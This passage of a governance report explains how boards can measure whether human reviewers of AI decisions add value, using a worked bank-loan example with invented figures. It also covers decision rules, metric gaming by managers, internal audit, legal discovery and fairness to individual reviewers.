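| Corrected and introduced errors | Whether to restrict overrides or end review for some cases |
| Missed errors | Whether reviewers need more time or better information |
| Severe incidents and near misses | Whether to restrict the AI or add another safeguard |
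| Reviewer workload | Whether to hire reviewers or send them fewer cases |
| Cost and delay | Whether the improvement is worth its price |
| Strength of evidence | Whether to act now or pay for a better test |
| Date of last measurement | Whether the figures still apply |
| Decision requested | What to vote on |

A board report should list severe incidents separately, because a total of wrong decisions hides them. It should include near misses alongside them. Newman thinks a board should worry when near-miss reports decline, because this often means staff have stopped raising problems.

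*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, measures workload by comparing the typical review time with the time available for a decision and by tracking the length of the queue. A bank could add the minimum time needed to read a file.

Managers can grade the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. It is strong if experts judged the AI's and the reviewer's answers blind, or if the company assigned cases at random. It is moderate if the comparison relies on an assumption the company has only partly checked, such as that officers receive similar files. Override rates and review times alone are weak evidence.

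### A sign-off page and a performance page

Suppose the bank's risk committee currently receives this summary:

> Officers reviewed 100% of cases and changed 5%. Managers found no serious breaches of procedure.

A performance page for the 10,000 loan decisions in the earlier worked example could look like this. It adds a few invented details, and the brackets show 95% ranges.

| | All cases | Routine | Unusual |
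|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled, all reviewed | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions, AI alone | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 340 | 250 | 90 |
| Corrected errors | 240 (210 to 270) | 60 (45 to 75) | 180 (155 to 205) |
| Introduced errors | 180 (155 to 205) | 150 (125 to 175) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| Missed errors | 80 (35 to 160) | 50 (15 to 115) | 30 (5 to 85) |
| Human added value | +60 (+20 to +100) | −90 (−120 to −60) | +150 (+120 to +180) |
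| Hours of review | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Cost of review | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

| | |
|---|---|
| Severe incidents | None, and two near misses. In a drill that added a zero to every loan, officers had the model switched off within 40 minutes. |
| Workload | Officers spend three minutes on a file whose documents take at least four to read. |
| Delay | Customers wait one working day for the review. |
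| Strength of evidence | Strong for corrected and introduced errors, because experts judged every override blind. Moderate for missed errors. Weak for severe incidents. |
| Last measured | November 2026, on the model now in use. |
| Decision requested | Keep reviewing unusual files. Let routine drafts take effect in stages, and check one in 20 of them. |

A director who saw only the sign-off summary would have no reason to change anything, but the performance page shows that review makes results worse on 80% of the files.

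The estimate of missed errors has the widest range because the experts judged all 500 overrides but only 950 of the 9,500 approved drafts, and found eight errors in those 950. Human added value doesn't depend on missed errors, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to keep or end the review.

At 20 minutes a case, judging the overrides takes about 167 hours and judging the approvals takes another 317, which together is almost as long as the review itself. A bank that only needs to know whether to keep the review can judge the overrides each quarter and the approvals once a year.

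The line on severe incidents is the easiest to misread. By the earlier rule for clean records, this bank could still have 14 severe incidents a year even if 10,000 files showed none.

### The choices the page opens

The directors can use these figures to compare several arrangements. The last two rows of this table rest on assumptions the bank would have to test.

| Choice | Wrong decisions per 10,000 | Staff hours |
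|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 340 | 500 |
| Review unusual files, sample routine ones | 250 | 233 |
| Redesign the review of routine files | 240 | 500 |
| Take the AI off unusual files, sample routine ones | 360 | 1,133 |

Under sampling, routine drafts take effect without review, and an expert later spends 20 minutes checking each of 400 chosen at random. The expert should expect to find about eight wrong drafts. The bank could agree to restore full review if the expert finds 14 or more. That would happen about 3% of the time if the model's error rate had not changed, and about 70% of the time if it had doubled.

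Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), criticises firms for relying on occasional, sample-based checks of models that change over time, and expects continuous monitoring in proportion to the stakes. The bank should therefore draw its sample every week and combine it with automatic limits, such as a cap on loan amounts.

Sampling also depends on sorting the files correctly. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the software labels a self-employed applicant with foreign income as routine, no officer will see the file. So the expert should also record how many sampled files were in the wrong group.

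In the redesign row, officers may override a routine draft only if they can point to a document that contradicts it. If this rule reduced the errors officers introduce from 150 to 40 and the errors they correct from 60 to 50, review would correct 10 more errors than it introduced. It would avoid 10 more errors than sampling but take 267 more hours, so it would be justified only if avoiding a wrong decision is worth more than about 27 hours of work.

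Restricting the AI looks worst here because the table assumes that officers working without it get 10% of unusual files wrong and take 30 minutes on each. Restricting it would be the right choice if the AI were refusing people unlawfully, or if its rare mistakes were disastrous and nobody could catch them.

### Proposed rules for acting on weak evidence

The page won't always be this clear, so directors should agree in advance how they will respond to an uncertain result. The following rules are proposals with no official standing.

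1. If the whole range for human added value is below zero, and mistakes are small and reversible, the company withdraws review from those cases in stages.
2. If the range includes zero, the company keeps the current arrangement until a fixed date and collects more cases. If the result is still unclear by then and mistakes are small and reversible, it chooses the cheaper arrangement.
3. If one mistake could kill, imprison or ruin someone, a low average error rate is not enough to end review. The company needs evidence about the severe mistakes themselves.
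4. If nobody has tested whether reviewers catch severe mistakes, the board assumes they don't. It permits the AI's use only within limits that would keep people safe without the review.
5. Figures that are past their maximum age, or that predate a major change to the model or the review, count as no evidence.

The rules for severe harm put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a safeguard, because the company cannot undo the harm if that person is wrong. They also stop managers from using an untested review to justify a dangerous use of AI. For example, a frontier developer's board would assume that staff approve an agent's dangerous commands until a seeded-error test shows otherwise, so until then the developer would have to restrict what the agent can reach.

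A calculation shows why directors can't settle such cases with an estimate of average costs. Review pays for itself against a rare disaster if

share of disasters that reviewers stop > cost of review ÷ (expected number of disasters × loss from each)

In the earlier example, ten years of review cost $1.2 million and a disaster would cost the bank $20 million. If the bank expects one disaster in ten years, reviewers need to stop only 6% of disasters to repay their cost. But by the earlier estimate, the true rate could be anywhere from one disaster every two years to one every 400. Reviewers would have to stop just 1.2% of disasters at the highest rate, while even perfect reviewers wouldn't repay their cost at the lowest. Directors have to choose which rate to plan for, and the minutes should record their choice and reasons.

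Reviewers can introduce severe errors too, so keeping the review isn't always the cautious option. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a tumour that the AI correctly flagged. A hospital could let radiologists add a warning to the AI's report but require a second opinion before they remove one. This would limit the harm from wrong overrides while keeping most of the benefit of correct ones, though it would mean more follow-up scans for healthy patients.

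### Where published advice stops

Published advice to directors covers parts of such a report, but much of it suggests only measures of activity. PwC warns boards against relying only on figures such as the number of AI users, yet its sample list includes the share of employees who use approved AI tools daily and the share who finish their AI training on time. In a guide from the directors' association NACD, *Implementing AI Governance*, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) suggest tracking the number of third-party AI tools in use, the money spent on them and the share of pilot projects that reach production.

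Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for the accountancy body ACCA, tell boards to ask how many AI decisions receive human review and what happens when there are too many for the reviewers. The answer to the first question could be "100%" even if the reviews catch few errors. Their better question, about controls in general, is when the figures last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. If the figures have never shown a problem, the manager may not be measuring anything that can go wrong.

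The Australian Institute of Company Directors, in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), wants reports to show how AI systems are performing and where risks are growing. The guide lists human review as a common control against inaccurate output but gives no way to test whether it works. Henderson and Smith of EY, in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, tell boards to make sure that someone is accountable for the quality of AI work and that the company tests its AI thoroughly, but a company could do both without testing its reviewers.

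Some research papers go further. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing how many planted faults reviewers catch without the AI's help. A bank that followed this advice would know much more about its reviewers, but it would still have to compare its results with those of the AI alone.

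Boards should see human added value because it measures a safeguard that managers cite to them, and the person who owns the risk needs to know whether that safeguard works. Newman, whose article also promotes courses in AI governance, disagrees with this emphasis and argues that boards need to know who owns each AI risk and how quickly problems reach that person, while managers should handle model performance. Ownership does matter, since a finding is useless if nobody has the power to act on it.

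### Targets and gaming

Once managers know which figures the board reads, some will try to improve the figures instead of the work, most obviously by setting a quota for overrides.

If the bank required officers to change 8% of drafts instead of the current 5%, they would have to override 300 more, but only 80 of the 9,500 drafts they now approve are wrong. If they chose at random, they would correct two or three wrong drafts and spoil about 297 right ones. Human added value would fall from +60 to about −235, while a board that tracked only the override rate would think reviewers were becoming more vigilant.

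Officers can't raise human added value just by overriding more or less often, but managers can still manipulate it. They could send reviewers files with obvious errors, move awkward cases from one group to another, or keep an old model whose mistakes are easy to correct. Several precautions make this harder:

- Software selects the cases for measurement at random, and the company defines its groups before anyone sees the results.
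- The page always shows the AI's own error count, so that directors notice if a gain comes from a worse model.
- Nobody's bonus depends on a single measure of review.

Newman advises boards to watch for sudden improvements with no matching change in operations. If introduced errors fall by half in a quarter, a director can ask what the officers did differently. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining the figures with reviews of individual cases. Managers could attach three anonymised files to the page, one showing a corrected error, one a missed error and one an introduced error. The auditor should choose the files, since managers might pick flattering ones.

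### Internal audit and outside checks

The head of lending shouldn't be the only person vouching for the lending figures. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. Internal audit is the usual remedy, because its staff work inside the company but report directly to the board.

Management should remain responsible for the measurement, since auditors who designed it would later be checking their own work. The auditors could draw their own sample from the raw logs, recalculate the totals, look for missing cases and confirm that the experts couldn't tell which answer came from the AI. They should also have someone judge some of the overrides again.

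They can work out beforehand how many mistakes by the experts would overturn the conclusion. If the experts mistook an introduced error for a corrected one, fixing the mistake lowers human added value by two. Thirty such mistakes among the 420 overrides that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right would therefore erase the overall gain of 60. The loss on routine files is less likely to be overturned, because erasing it would take 45 mistakes in the opposite direction among only 210 overrides. A small recheck could support the decision on routine files but leave the overall figure in doubt.

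The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2024) has published an AI auditing framework that includes a starter checklist. But APRA found that many internal audit teams at the large financial firms it examined lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. These teams may still be able to check the sampling and arithmetic, and could hire specialists for the rest.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements: a team of employees, an outside firm, and an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees pose less of a security risk but may be less independent. Fully outsourced audits are more independent but spread sensitive information further. The mixed arrangement lets the company give outside specialists only the access they need.

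Timing audits is harder at these companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models appeared about every 110 days, so an annual audit could cover a model that the company had since replaced three times. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, because checks of a model's behaviour go out of date much faster than checks of who has authority over it. How much value human reviewers add depends on the model, so auditors would have to check that value on the faster schedule.

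Outside checks have limits too. The Australian directors' institute warns against relying too heavily on external experts, and APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. A vendor's certificate may show how well its model performs, but the vendor has not tested the bank's officers.

### Directors' time and expertise

Directors could reasonably object that they lack the time and knowledge for another report. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026), which surveyed 772 directors and executives, says most boards have not yet made AI a regular agenda item. Walker and Fallon Smith cite a Deloitte study in which 66% of directors had limited or no knowledge of AI.

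The page requires less expertise than many AI reports because it contains counts of right and wrong decisions, not technical measures of the model. A director who can read a table of loan losses can read it. Noticing what could make the figures wrong is harder, but the grade for strength of evidence and the auditor's note should help.

The time this takes is a stronger objection for a company with hundreds of AI systems, but the board needs a page only for those where mistakes are serious or review is expensive. A committee could read these pages each quarter and send the full board only the decisions it lacks the authority to make. For a low-stakes chatbot, a manager can apply the same rules without any director seeing the figures.

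### Findings that end up in court

A company's lawyers may not want a written record that its reviewers do worse than its AI, because the other side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents through discovery. Cox (2026) warns in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* that a company's AI testing can become an issue in discovery.

Lawyers have limited means of keeping such a report secret. According to a Utah State Bar memo (2026), protection for lawyers' working material covers only documents prepared in anticipation of litigation. The law firm KJK says that AI doesn't change the basic rules of confidentiality and privilege. DLA Piper (2026) describes a ruling that a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool were not privileged, partly because the defendant hadn't used it to get legal advice. These sources discuss AI records in general, not board reports on reviewers. But a quarterly report written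 to run the business seems unlikely to qualify for protection, and copying in a lawyer probably wouldn't change that.

The risk remains even if the bank doesn't measure oversight performance, because the wrong decisions and the logs still exist. A claimant's expert could reassess a sample of the bank's loans and present the results in court before the directors had seen any such results themselves. Akin Gump describes a company that published AI-generated answers without checking them thoroughly. One answer misstated the company's compliance with disclosure rules, and the resulting inquiry raised the question of whether the board had done its duty.

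Ignoring a finding is the greater danger. If the bank keeps the routine review after seeing the report, it adds about 36 wrong decisions a month, and any of those applicants could use the report's date to show that the bank knew. Managers should send the board a proposed response with the finding, and the minutes should record the decision, the reasons and a deadline. "Officers introduced 150 errors in 7,840 correct routine drafts" is safer and more accurate wording than "officers are negligent".

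If the figures suggest that officers are breaking lending law, the company should consult lawyers at once. The lawyers' advice may be privileged even if the figures aren't. Some legal risk will remain. A company that faces many lawsuits could reasonably ask its lawyers to help design the report, but letting them cancel the measurement would be much harder to justify.

### Fairness to individual reviewers

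If managers break the page down by officer, the differences they see may be due to luck. Suppose ten equally skilled officers share the 10,000 files. Each makes about 42 overrides that turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, and each truly adds a net of about six correct decisions. By luck alone, the best officer would typically appear to add 16 and the worst to subtract four, so a manager who rewarded the first and dismissed the second would be responding to chance.

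More data would reduce the effect of luck, but comparing officers who handle different files would still be unfair. Some of their errors also result from a staffing decision that gives them three minutes for documents that take four to read.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that reviewers also need organisational protection to judge independently. Officers who expect punishment for every error they introduce will stop overriding drafts, and missed errors will rise. They may also stop reporting near misses, which the board needs to hear about.

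The board report should not name individual officers. Managers can use individual results for training if officers can see the cases behind them and dispute the experts' judgement. To discipline an officer, managers need different evidence, such as repeated approvals of files the officer never opened, or a year of tests in which the officer caught a low share of planted errors compared with colleagues who had the same kinds of file and the same amount of time.
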